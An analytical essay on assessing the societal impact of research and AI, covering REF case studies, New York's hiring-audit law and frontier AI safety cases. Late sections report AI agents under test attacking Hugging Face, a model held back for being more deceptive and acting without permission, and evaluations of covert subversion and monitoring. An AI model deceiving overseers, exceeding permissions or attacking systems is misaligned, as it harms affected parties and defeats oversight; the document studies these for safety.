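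Assessing impact after the fact removes the need to forecast it, but evaluators must still score it consistently and decide which research contributed to it. Many REF evaluators had little experience of judging societal impact, so the REF trained them beforehand to make their scores more consistent. To show attribution, universities submit case studies that use documents and testimonials to explain how a piece of research led to a change. If a health ministry changes its policy after reading work from six universities, each may be able to claim truthfully that its own work was important.

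The incentives also distort what universities submit. Universities choose their own cases and send in their greatest successes, so the cases can't be used to work out how often research helps anyone. They have reason to prefer impacts that are easy to document, such as a citation in a government report, over a slow change in how teachers think. Some employ staff to find and write the cases. About half of the impact work in REF 2021 got four stars and most of the rest got three. This may be because the research was very good or because universities have become skilled at choosing and describing it.

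For AI, the REF's most serious gap is that universities have no reason to report harm, a gap it shares with NSF's criterion. A developer writing REF-style case studies of its own model would include the hospital that diagnoses patients faster and leave out the law firm that stopped hiring trainees. Letting someone outside the company choose half of the cases would easily fix this.

### Counting contacts instead of outcomes

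Jack Spaapen and Leonie van Drooge proposed a different approach in 2011, based on a European research project called SIAMPI. It looks at "productive interactions" between researchers and the people who might use their work. Some are personal, such as a meeting or joint project. Others happen through something like a report, an exhibition or a piece of software, or involve money or equipment. An interaction is productive if it leads people to try to use the research.

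This makes both delay and attribution much easier to handle. An evaluator can ask the nurses who met the researchers whether they have started trying a new procedure, without having to wait 15 years or prove that a paper saved lives. The approach also gives researchers useful information while they can still change the project.

The manager would report whether the developers had worked with teachers before launch and what either side did differently as a result. By Wednesday night, she could write, for example, that the teachers asked for a mode in which the model comments on a draft but won't write one, and that the company built it.

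Contact with users does not necessarily benefit society, which is an obvious weakness of measuring impact by productive interactions. A company could hold 40 meetings with teachers and ignore everything they said. Lobbying a minister might well count as a productive interaction too. If reviewers only count meetings, researchers and companies will hold more of them. Reviewers would have to ask what the meetings changed, and also ask people who were not invited, such as the pupils.

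### What a company can measure, and when

Some of the effects that belong on the manager's page are open to measurement before launch, and others aren't:

| When | What someone can measure |
|---|---|
| Before release | Energy used in training; performance in different languages; leaks of personal information in tests; how far the model shifts volunteers' opinions in an experiment |
| Only after release | Which tasks people hand over to the model; errors and complaints among different groups of users; organised misuse; changes in hiring in exposed occupations |
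| No agreed method | One model's share of a change in national employment; its effect on the quality of public debate; whether its benefits to some people outweigh its harms to others |

The first row is mostly base-level evaluation, and society-level evaluation can't begin until the second. Even there, a company can measure a change in hiring much more easily than explain it.

If a company releases a model to everyone on the same day, there is no comparison group for measuring its effects later. A company with a tutoring product could instead offer it to 200 schools and choose 100 of them at random to start a year early. Examiners who didn't know which pupils had used the product could then grade essays from both groups. The difference in grades would be a good estimate of the product's effect over that year, though pupils in the other 100 schools might use a rival chatbot at home, which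 would make the effect look smaller.

The manager would learn more about the essays from a trial like that than from any statement written before launch, but it wouldn't settle everything in the third row. Pupils with the tutor might write clearer essays but have fewer ideas of their own. The examiners could measure both if they agreed on what counts as an idea, but parents, teachers and employers could still reasonably disagree about whether the children were better off.

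## Why requirements turn into routine compliance

The school trial would take a year and cost the manager's company a lot of money, whereas a vague paragraph about education would take her twenty minutes. If the paragraph is enough to get the model released on Thursday, even a hardworking, honest manager might choose it simply because she has other work to do.

Most box-ticking probably comes from choices like hers. Apart from what they would do out of conscience, people tend to put only as much effort into a requirement as benefits them.

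### A simple model of effort

Suppose an author is deciding whether to do some extra work to deal with a possible harm. The work costs c. Skipping it adds a chance p that someone catches the problem, in which case she suffers a loss L. If she cares only about her own costs, she does the work when

p × L > c

In a hypothetical case, a conference rejects a team's paper for technical reasons, and one reviewer also objects that the team used photographs of people without their consent. The team plans to submit the paper elsewhere. Replacing the photographs would take 40 hours, and a rejection over them would set the team back the equivalent of 400 hours. Replacing them is therefore worth the time only if it lowers the chance of that rejection by more than 10 percentage points.

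The new reviewers haven't seen the old objection, so they would have to notice the problem themselves. If each of n reviewers notices it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them raises it again is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With three reviewers and a q of 10 percent, the chance that at least one raises such a concern is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If the conference rejects one in 20 of the papers whose reviewers do so, the team's chance of losing its place is about 1.4 percent, an expected loss of about 5 hours. A team that considers only hours would not spend 40 to avoid that loss.

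But the team could spend one hour on a paragraph admitting that the lack of consent is a limitation. If this halves the chance of rejection, it saves nearly three hours, so writing the paragraph is worth the time, unlike getting new photographs. Among the 446 resubmitted ICLR papers, twice as many authors responded to an ethics flag mainly by changing the wording as by changing their procedures or methods.

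The real q, the chance that a single reviewer catches a problem, is hard to estimate. In most of the ICLR review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, one reviewer out of three to five had raised the concern, which suggests a q of about 25 percent. At that rate, at least one of three reviewers would catch a problem 58 percent of the time. But the sample excludes problems that no reviewer noticed, so 25 percent is probably too high. The formula also ignores that reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same things.

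The model also leaves out conscience. It predicts that nobody would have worked hard on a NeurIPS statement in 2020, when a poor one could not get a paper rejected, yet a few teams clearly did. It also assumes that authors can see the potential harms of their work. Prunkl and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the causes of weak impact statements, and a bigger penalty does little to change what someone writes if she sincerely believes her project is harmless.

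### The missing audits in New York City

Employers face few consequences for complying poorly, or not at all, with New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. Those that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year, publish the results on their websites, and tell job applicants about the tools.

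For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but the rate was still only 5 percent among the 267 that had openings.

The study doesn't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are less informative about shops and warehouses.

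An employer can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a full year of one violation. But the city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the researchers knew of no complaints. An employer that put the chance of a full year's fine at 1 percent would expect to lose $5,475.

Publishing can also be riskier than staying silent. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators may investigate if one group's pass rate is less than four fifths of another's. If software passes 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below that threshold. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish such ratios but doesn't set a minimum, and it doesn't protect them from lawsuits based on what they publish. If posting an unfavourable audit added a 2 percent chance of a $1 million settlement (these numbers are also invented), the expected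 cost would be $20,000, nearly four times the expected fine.

Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. One would expect this gap if employers mostly publish good results, but the researchers could not prove that they do.

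Enforcement does not seem to have improved much since. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one. Even if only half of the 17 were real, an employer that ignored the law was unlikely to be caught in a review.

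### Criteria nobody can state, and people who judge themselves

The law's definition of a covered tool makes enforcement harder. A tool that produces a score counts only if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives its score 60 percent of the weight and the interview 40 percent, and the other does the reverse. The first needs an audit, but the second can reasonably say it doesn't, and an applicant can't tell which company she is dealing with.

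Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it did not. Many may have been right. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city in order to comply, though it still used them elsewhere. This effect of the law would not show up in a count of posted audits. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered.

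Public bodies have the same problem. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* describes an audit of state agencies. The office for the aging was unsure whether the state's AI policy covered its AI companion device for older people. The motor vehicles department, the only audited agency with its own AI rules, had exempted its facial recognition system from them, although state guidelines clearly define such systems as AI.

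In New York City, a later state audit raised concerns about relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That may well be progress, but the count doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

Vague criteria and self-assessment make each other worse. When people assess their own work against vague criteria, almost any answer is defensible, so outsiders have trouble spotting errors they could often catch under a clear rule. Even an honest person may not know what a good answer looks like. Only about half of the NSF staff in the Board's survey, who ran the reviews, thought it was clear how to assess Broader Impacts.

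### What academics say about their own impact claims

Applicants for research grants judge themselves differently, because they have to predict the benefits of their own work. In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) interviewed 50 academics about the impact statements that funders required in Australia and in the UK, where they were called Pathways to Impact. According to Times Higher Education, the interviewees were senior academics at two research-intensive universities, one in each country, and some had also reviewed such statements.

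Many academics in the study described exaggeration as normal. In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), a post about the study, Chubb and Watermeyer quote one UK professor: "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another said they would not believe their own claims but thought the claims would help win the money. An Australian professor said anyone too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with the head of department.

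The UK research councils told applicants who saw no route to impact to explain why in their impact statement, although they expected this to be rare. They also maintained that scientific excellence came first. Interviewees disagreed about whether impact affected funding decisions, and some of those who had assessed grants said that it did not. For an applicant who doesn't know whether the panel cares about impact, a confident story is safer than admitting there is no clear route to it, because the story takes little effort to write and nobody can check it for years.

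Aidan Byrne, a former chief executive of the Australian Research Council, one of the bodies under criticism, replied that a small number of proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. Reviewers can probably catch the wildest claims, but they disagree a lot about ordinary proposals, so it is hard to believe that they reliably detect a modest exaggeration about something that hasn't happened yet.

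However, interviews with 50 people at two universities can't show how common lying is, and the interviewees did not all mean the same thing by "embellishment". An Australian lecturer described it as being imaginative, not telling lies. Chubb and Watermeyer complained that headlines about their study had exaggerated its findings. The interviews are good evidence that the requirement put pressure on honest people, but we can infer little from them about how many gave in.

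*Impact agenda or impact phantom* (Watermeyer, 2020) describes UKRI's plan to drop the statements as an opportunity to replace the old incentives with "a more meaningful social compact".

### Late reviews and copied answers

Timing affects c. If someone had objected to the photographs before the team collected them, choosing other pictures might have taken 4 hours instead of 40. Once the paper is written, admitting the problem also means admitting that months of work depend on it.

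Some evidence supports this, though no study has isolated the effect of timing. More than half of the respondents in Stanford's early review said it influenced their project's design, whereas relatively few flagged ICLR papers showed a relevant change to the research. But the Stanford result is self-reported, and that review could also hold up funding, so timing may explain only part of the difference.

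Templates make complying easier for careful and careless authors alike. Prunkl and colleagues noted in 2021 that instructions that are too detailed may produce boilerplate, while instructions that are too loose leave people with no idea what to write. The nanoscience applicants who felt out of their depth had too little guidance, whereas ICML's stock sentence encourages boilerplate.

Copying is a problem in New York too. *Null Compliance* found 18 posted audits but only 13 different reports, because some employers using the same software posted the same report. The city lets employers pool their data with other users of a tool, but each employer is supposed to publish its own report. A shared report can't show an applicant how the software treats people at the company she is applying to. None of the 13 reports explained its numbers well enough to help her decide whether to apply.

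### What Prunkl and colleagues expected

Prunkl and colleagues wrote their analysis soon after the first NeurIPS statements, so it works partly as a set of predictions. Besides a false sense of security, they warned of:

- statements that are uninformative, biased or too speculative
- trivialisation, if a short text makes predicting social effects look easy
- resentment of the task, which could spread to responsible research in general
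- the impression that individual engineers are the right people to judge impact, or that ethics is something to add at the end
- a research community split along political or institutional lines

The first prediction has the most support, since hardly any of the 2021 NeurIPS statements that Liu and colleagues sampled described a step their authors had taken to reduce harm. There is some evidence of the predicted resentment among security researchers, although many of those interviewed also found ethics sections useful for reflection. There is much less evidence of trivialisation or a political split.

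Prunkl and colleagues also expected company researchers to face more pressure than academics, because an employer may want to hide risks that could hurt sales or lead to lawsuits. Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers' employees, who described much the same pressure.

### How firms reshape assessments

A company can weaken an assessment without anyone deciding to. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, argues that regulators have to rely on the firms that build a system, because those firms have the information and expertise. This gives a firm much discretion over how it does the assessment, and its staff will use that discretion in ways that suit the firm's existing goals.

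Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on employment law. When a law is vague, firms respond with measures they know how to set up, such as training courses and diversity offices. Their managers talk more about lawsuits and the business benefits of diversity than about discrimination. Eventually judges treat the courses and offices as evidence that the firm obeys the law, even if discrimination hasn't fallen. Selbst expects something similar from impact assessments. A company might turn a moral question, such as whether to sell a product at all, into a technical question about improving the product, because engineers can answer the technical question.

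Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan view the same process more favorably. They found that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary business risk management. That seems right where protecting people also protects the company. Treating harm as a business risk helps much less where the two conflict, for example if an honest assessment would mean giving up a profitable market. For those cases, Selbst recommends that legislators require some minimum results as well as a procedure.

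He still thinks assessments are worth requiring. They aim to make firms consider harm early and to leave a record of what the firms decided and tested. He expects firms to frustrate the first aim, at least in the short term. But the record can help regulators write better rules later even if many firms comply badly, and over time the habit of keeping it could help make the industry more accountable.

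This is a good reply, but it works best when the missing records resemble the published ones, and New York's audits suggest they may not. If employers post their audits when the numbers look good and hide them when they don't, a regulator who reads only the posted ones will conclude that hiring software is almost always fair. She would learn more from a small random sample of employers than from a large number of volunteers. Selbst's second aim can be met without full compliance, but only if regulators have a way to estimate what is missing or the power to demand it.

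### Comparing the remedies

The photograph example shows how some remedies could interact. The chance of the conference rejecting the paper over the concern is the chance that reviewers raise it, multiplied by the chance that the conference then rejects the paper, so increasing only one of these may not be enough.

| Change | Chance reviewers raise it | Chance of rejection if they do | Expected loss | Cost of fixing the data |
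|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 5% | 5 hours | 40 hours |
| Six reviewers instead of three | 47% | 5% | 9 hours | 40 hours |
| New reviewers learn of the old concern | 100% | 5% | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| The conference rejects more often | 27% | 20% | 22 hours | 40 hours |
| Both of the previous two | 100% | 20% | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| Review before data collection | 27% | 5% | 5 hours | 4 hours |

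Replacing the photographs is worthwhile only in the last two rows. The numbers are invented, and different ones would give a different pattern, but they illustrate why earlier review can work even when reviewers have little power, because it makes the right choice easier. The drawbacks are that early plans are vague, many of the reviewed projects will never finish, and someone has to review a project again if its plan changes.

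**Carrying concerns forward**, as Nishi and colleagues propose for conferences, is the least tested remedy because no trial has shown how authors would respond. It would mainly hurt authors whose first reviewer was wrong, since the mistaken accusation would stay with their paper when they resubmit it.

The evidence is better for the power to withhold money, publication or a release, at least as a way to get people to respond. Security researchers started writing ethics sections when a conference rejected papers that lacked them. At NeurIPS in 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers sent 13 technically strong papers with ethical concerns to advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets. Removing a dataset changes the work itself, which revising an impact section may not do.

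When reviewers can block projects, their mistakes also do more harm. Prunkl and colleagues cite many studies in which research ethics committees varied widely in their decisions, and a committee that can stop a project will sometimes stop a good one. Even a correct decision to wait does harm if people would have benefited from the product in the meantime. The academics Chubb and Watermeyer interviewed exaggerated because money was at stake, so a review that can block a project but does little to check claims may get more dishonest answers than one without that power.

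Independent assessors should reduce the problems of self-assessment, but under Local Law 144, which already requires them, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, then decides whether to post the report. Selbst doubts that outside assessors would change much, because they would depend on the industry for work and would want a reputation for being easy to deal with. A regulator could avoid this dependence by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. That would cost more, and most employers would still be renting their hiring software, so usually neither they nor their auditors could inspect the data the vendor used to train it.

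**Publishing the answers** lets outsiders check them, and the study of ICLR flags would have been impossible without public reviews. But a public document on a company's website can still be very hard to find. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. A single public register would cheaply fix most of this problem. Publication also makes authors more guarded, especially if a candid answer could end up in court. A law could protect employers from lawsuits based on the audits they post, but then people the software treated unfairly might lose their best evidence.

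**Checks after release** are the only remedy here that can show whether the original answers were true. They would also make exaggeration riskier, since a researcher who promised to transform dairy farming would know that someone would later ask farmers whether it had happened. New York's experience suggests that waiting for complaints is not enough, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) now requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Checks after release require continuing staff time and access to data that may be private, and the harm may already have happened by the time they take place.

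Impact assessments take up a larger share of a small team's time. A 40-hour assessment uses a third of a week's work for a team of three, but about 0.3 percent for a company of 300. **Exempting low-stakes work** would spare many small teams and let reviewers spend longer on the projects that need it.

Deciding who gets the exemption is difficult. New York let employers judge for themselves whether they were exempt, so outsiders can no longer tell who is exempt and who is breaking the law. A better rule would use facts that someone else can check, such as how many people use a system and whether it affects their jobs or benefits. Exempt teams could file a one-line reason, and a reviewer could examine a random 5 percent of them. Some dangerous projects would still be exempt, because a small team can build something harmful and a tool can badly hurt its few users.

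## How a frontier AI safety case works

Any sensible exemption for low-stakes work would exclude frontier AI models. Companies have begun to adopt safety cases for these models. A safety case has to set out every step from the evidence to the conclusion and list the reasons why the conclusion could be wrong.

### From the top claim to the evidence

Suppose a company wants to show that its new model can't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. It would make an inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm. If tests showed that the model had this ability, the company would need a different argument, for example that people can trust the model not to use it.

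*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a template that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute wrote for an inability argument about cyber misuse. The top two levels of the claim tree below follow that template. The lower level is a simplified, invented example.

- Top claim: Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Sub-claim A: The model would give no real help to people attempting known kinds of attack, even without safeguards.
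    - A1: The company has identified the ways in which such help could lead to serious damage.
    - A2: The test tasks are no harder than the matching steps of a real attack.
    - A3: The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
    - A4: The model failed the tasks.
  - Sub-claim B: The model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
    - B1: Security specialists spent a month looking for new methods with the model's help and found none.

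Evidence for A4 would include the test logs, but they don't establish sub-claim A on their own. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence and the claims. If the model fails tasks that are no harder than the real one, and the testers tried as hard as an attacker would, then it should also fail the real one. Without A3, it would be possible that the model failed only because the testers gave up early.

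Sub-claim B is less well supported. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template for supporting this claim directly with evidence but no argument. In the invented version, B1 shows that one group of specialists found nothing in a month. The company would still have to explain why a larger group with a year wouldn't find something.

A defeater is a doubt that could undermine part of a safety case. For example, a critic might point out that the testers ran the model ten times, but an attacker can run it a thousand times. The company could respond by running more tests, changing the model, or weakening its top claim. Barrett and colleagues want people outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

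The top claim also holds only for the use and setting it describes. If the company later connected the model to software that can scan other people's networks, the old test results might no longer apply, and someone would have to recheck the argument from A1 down.

A real safety case would be far longer than this one. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety arguments for more dangerous models and said that a full safety case "could easily be hundreds of pages long". The sketches left out most of the measurements and experimental designs that a full case would need.

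### One weak link

Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how confident a reader should be in the top claim. They took a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and combined the confidence in each one in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, which assumes that they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

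confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

The second method gives the worst case, however the doubts are related. By either method, reaching 95 percent for this small fragment took 99.3 percent confidence in every component. The first row below is their result, and the others apply the same formulas to invented numbers:

| Confidence in the seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
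|---|---|---|
| All at 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| Six at 99.3%, one at 80% | 77% | 76% |
| All at 95% | 70% | 65% |
| All at 90% | 48% | 30% |

If the 80 percent in the second row is the company's confidence that its testers brought out the model's full capabilities, raising it to 99.3 percent would add 18 points to the product, while raising any other component to complete certainty would add only about half a point. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing doubts based partly on this kind of calculation, and also on how likely each doubt is to prove justified and how much work it would take to settle.

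A confidence of 77 percent is a measure of how well the argument supports the claim. It does not mean there is a 23 percent chance of a disaster, because the model may still be harmless even if the testers missed something and the argument fails.

Longer arguments need even more confidence in each component. With 50 independent components, each would need about 99.9 percent confidence to give 95 percent overall. That figure seems hard to justify for a judgement about what attackers will do next year.

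A company can strengthen its safety case by adding a second argument. If two independent arguments each had an 80 percent chance of being sound, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one was sound. But two arguments that depend on the same testers aren't independent, so the real gain could be much smaller.

The company could also make a weaker claim. It can be more confident that "the chance of an attack causing over $1 billion in damage is below 1 percent" than that there is no risk at all. But it would then have to publish the amount of risk it is willing to accept, which most frontier developers have avoided doing. Standards in aviation and car-making help engineers decide how much assurance is enough for a given risk. Frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself.

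The individual probabilities are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasoning, but used language models in place of the experts. This makes the procedure easier for an outsider to repeat, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence but thought that trying could still improve a safety case. That seems right, since the calculation is more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for deciding whether 94 percent is enough.

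### The Nimrod and paper safety

The UK nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Their use later spread to offshore oil and gas installations, cars and healthcare. Under British safety regulation, the government often sets a goal and the operator must show how it will meet that goal. This approach suits complicated technology, because regulators can't write a rule for every part, but it relies heavily on the operator's honesty and care.

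In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft only a few years earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But the people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

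Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents like this, which get a system approved without making it safer. The Nimrod project had a written argument, a log of hazards and an outside adviser, so a checklist of required features would probably not have revealed the problem. An AI company could make the same mistake by assuming that a new model is safe because the last one caused no disaster. It would have much less justification, because its record might cover six months instead of thirty years, and the new model can do things the last one couldn't.

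One disaster doesn't show that safety cases usually fail. Papers on AI safety cases often cite the method's long use in dangerous industries as a reason to adopt it. That history doesn't show how many accidents safety cases have prevented, so it is better evidence that regulators find the method workable than that it saves lives.

### Does the AI version come too late?

Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases could help with AI, but argue that the AI researchers who borrowed the method left out much of what makes it useful. In traditional safety engineering, work on the case begins during design and continues until the system goes out of service. Most published AI versions focus on release. The developer tests a finished model, fails to find a dangerous ability, and argues that it can therefore release the model.

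They compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers argue that an engine is safe by pointing to design decisions that made failure less likely, as well as to tests such as firing birds at it. A developer following this approach would list possible hazards before training, remove those it could, reduce the others, and record who accepted the remaining risk and why.

The comparison is good but limited, because engineers understand fairly well how a blade's thickness affects its strength, while AI developers understand much less well how a choice of training data affects what a model will do. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished system. This is also a reason to start earlier, because a late test may reveal a problem that nobody knows how to remove.

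Some researchers who write AI safety cases had already answered part of this criticism. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies to decisions about whether a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. Clymer and colleagues, whose 2024 paper shaped much of the later work, focused on deployment but said developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. A later paper by Hilton and colleagues discusses a separate safety case for the first stage of training.

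Feakins and colleagues reply that these papers give development too little attention, and that splitting the case by stage hides how early decisions affect later ones. They seem right about the first point, but the second is less convincing because a company needs a decision before each expensive stage and can carry the evidence and unresolved doubts from one stage to the next.

Feakins and colleagues also criticize how AI researchers define harm, and this criticism may matter more. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. A model that constantly flatters its users could cause psychological harm even if it never causes a catastrophe. A safety case that defines harm narrowly enough can be correct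 in every detail and still leave out most of what worries people.

### Arguing for a conclusion

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people's judgement worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a model is safe will look hardest for evidence that it is, and may explain away an odd test result that they would have investigated if asked to estimate the risk.

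Feakins and colleagues respond that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk gathered throughout development. This answers the complaint that safety cases distract from evidence, but only partly addresses the incentive to reach the conclusion the company wants. The people who handle early evidence also know what that conclusion is, as the people working on the Nimrod did.

A better remedy may be to have someone else argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read this argument, which they call a "risk case", alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason to use the term carefully, but it has little bearing on whether reviewers would benefit from hearing both sides. The main difficulty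 is that whoever argues the risk case needs as much access and time as the team arguing for safety.

### What companies have promised

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was proposing to require something less at first.

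Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, as described in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing all affected runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case.

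The dissent report is a sensible answer to Greenblatt's objection, and a veto before training continues partly answers Feakins and colleagues. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. By the time reinforcement learning begins, OpenAI has already made many decisions about the model's design and initial training data. The person writing the dissent report and the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI.

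OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. OpenAI says these requirements have slowed its releases. It also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and continued tasks without asking permission. This shows that test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a safety case played any part in the decision.

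Outsiders have some access too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert
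- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did

These could be the sub-claims of a safety case, but multiplying their probabilities can mislead. If the last claim is false, the third becomes much harder to believe, because nobody would have noticed the attempts.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

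Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. One advantage of a risk report over a safety case is that its author can conclude that the risk is high without having failed at the task. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, says that METR questioned the methodology of one such report but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is reassuring about that model, but if the method is weak, it may be wrong about the next one.

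It is also less clear what happens if a Risk Report is unfavorable. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi lists, says the current policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

The documents cover different stages and harms, and only some of them are safety cases:

| Document | Stage | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|
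| OpenAI's September guidelines | Reinforcement learning | Cheating on tasks, escape from test environments and other misaligned behaviour |
| OpenAI's November account | Training, internal use and release | Misaligned behaviour, and failures to contain or detect it |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Mainly release | Cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic's 2024 sketches | Training and deployment | Catastrophe |
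| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Training and deployment | Catastrophic risks |

A newer OpenAI proposal, aimed mainly at keeping humans in control, would require developers across the industry to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

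Of the risks these documents cover, harmful manipulation comes closest to a broad effect on society. It appears in the governance framework, which OpenAI applies mostly to models it has released to the public. The September guidelines for safety cases cover what a model might do during training, before the public can use it.

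## Whether a safety case can include societal impact

To include the pupils' essays in a safety case, the manager's company would have to make and support a claim about them, for example that after a year, pupils in schools that use the model will write at least as well as pupils in other schools. If the company couldn't support that claim, its argument that the model is acceptably safe would fail, and it would have to postpone the launch.

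That is a heavy consequence for a forecast about homework, and there are gentler ways to connect societal impact to a release decision.

### Four designs

| Design | What the company writes about the essays | What happens if the news is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A societal claim inside the safety case | A claim that pupils' writing won't get worse, with evidence | No release until the company fixes the problem or narrows the claim |
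| A separate ethics case, linked to the safety case | An argument that the benefits and harms to pupils, teachers and others are acceptable overall | Senior staff have to consider it alongside the safety case |
| A disclosure with no pass mark | What the company knows and doesn't know about effects on writing | Nothing automatic, but outsiders can respond |
| A duty to monitor after release | What the company will measure, and which results would make it reconsider | The company has to reopen its decision |

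A company could combine these, and probably should, since different effects suit different designs.

The second design depends on the link between the two cases, because an ethics case that nobody has to read before the launch is just a long disclosure. The link also brings in harms that a safety case can miss. Suppose the company scans users' conversations to catch people planning cyberattacks. In a safety case about cyberattacks, the scanning would count only as a benefit, while a linked ethics case would have to include the loss of privacy for everyone else.

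Monitoring fits the kind of safety case that Feakins and colleagues defend, which is maintained throughout a system's life. OpenAI suggests that monitoring may suit manipulation better than testing before release. But monitoring by itself produces only reports. To make it a duty that can change the release decision, the company has to write down in advance which result would reopen that decision.

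### Methods for arguing that a system is ethical

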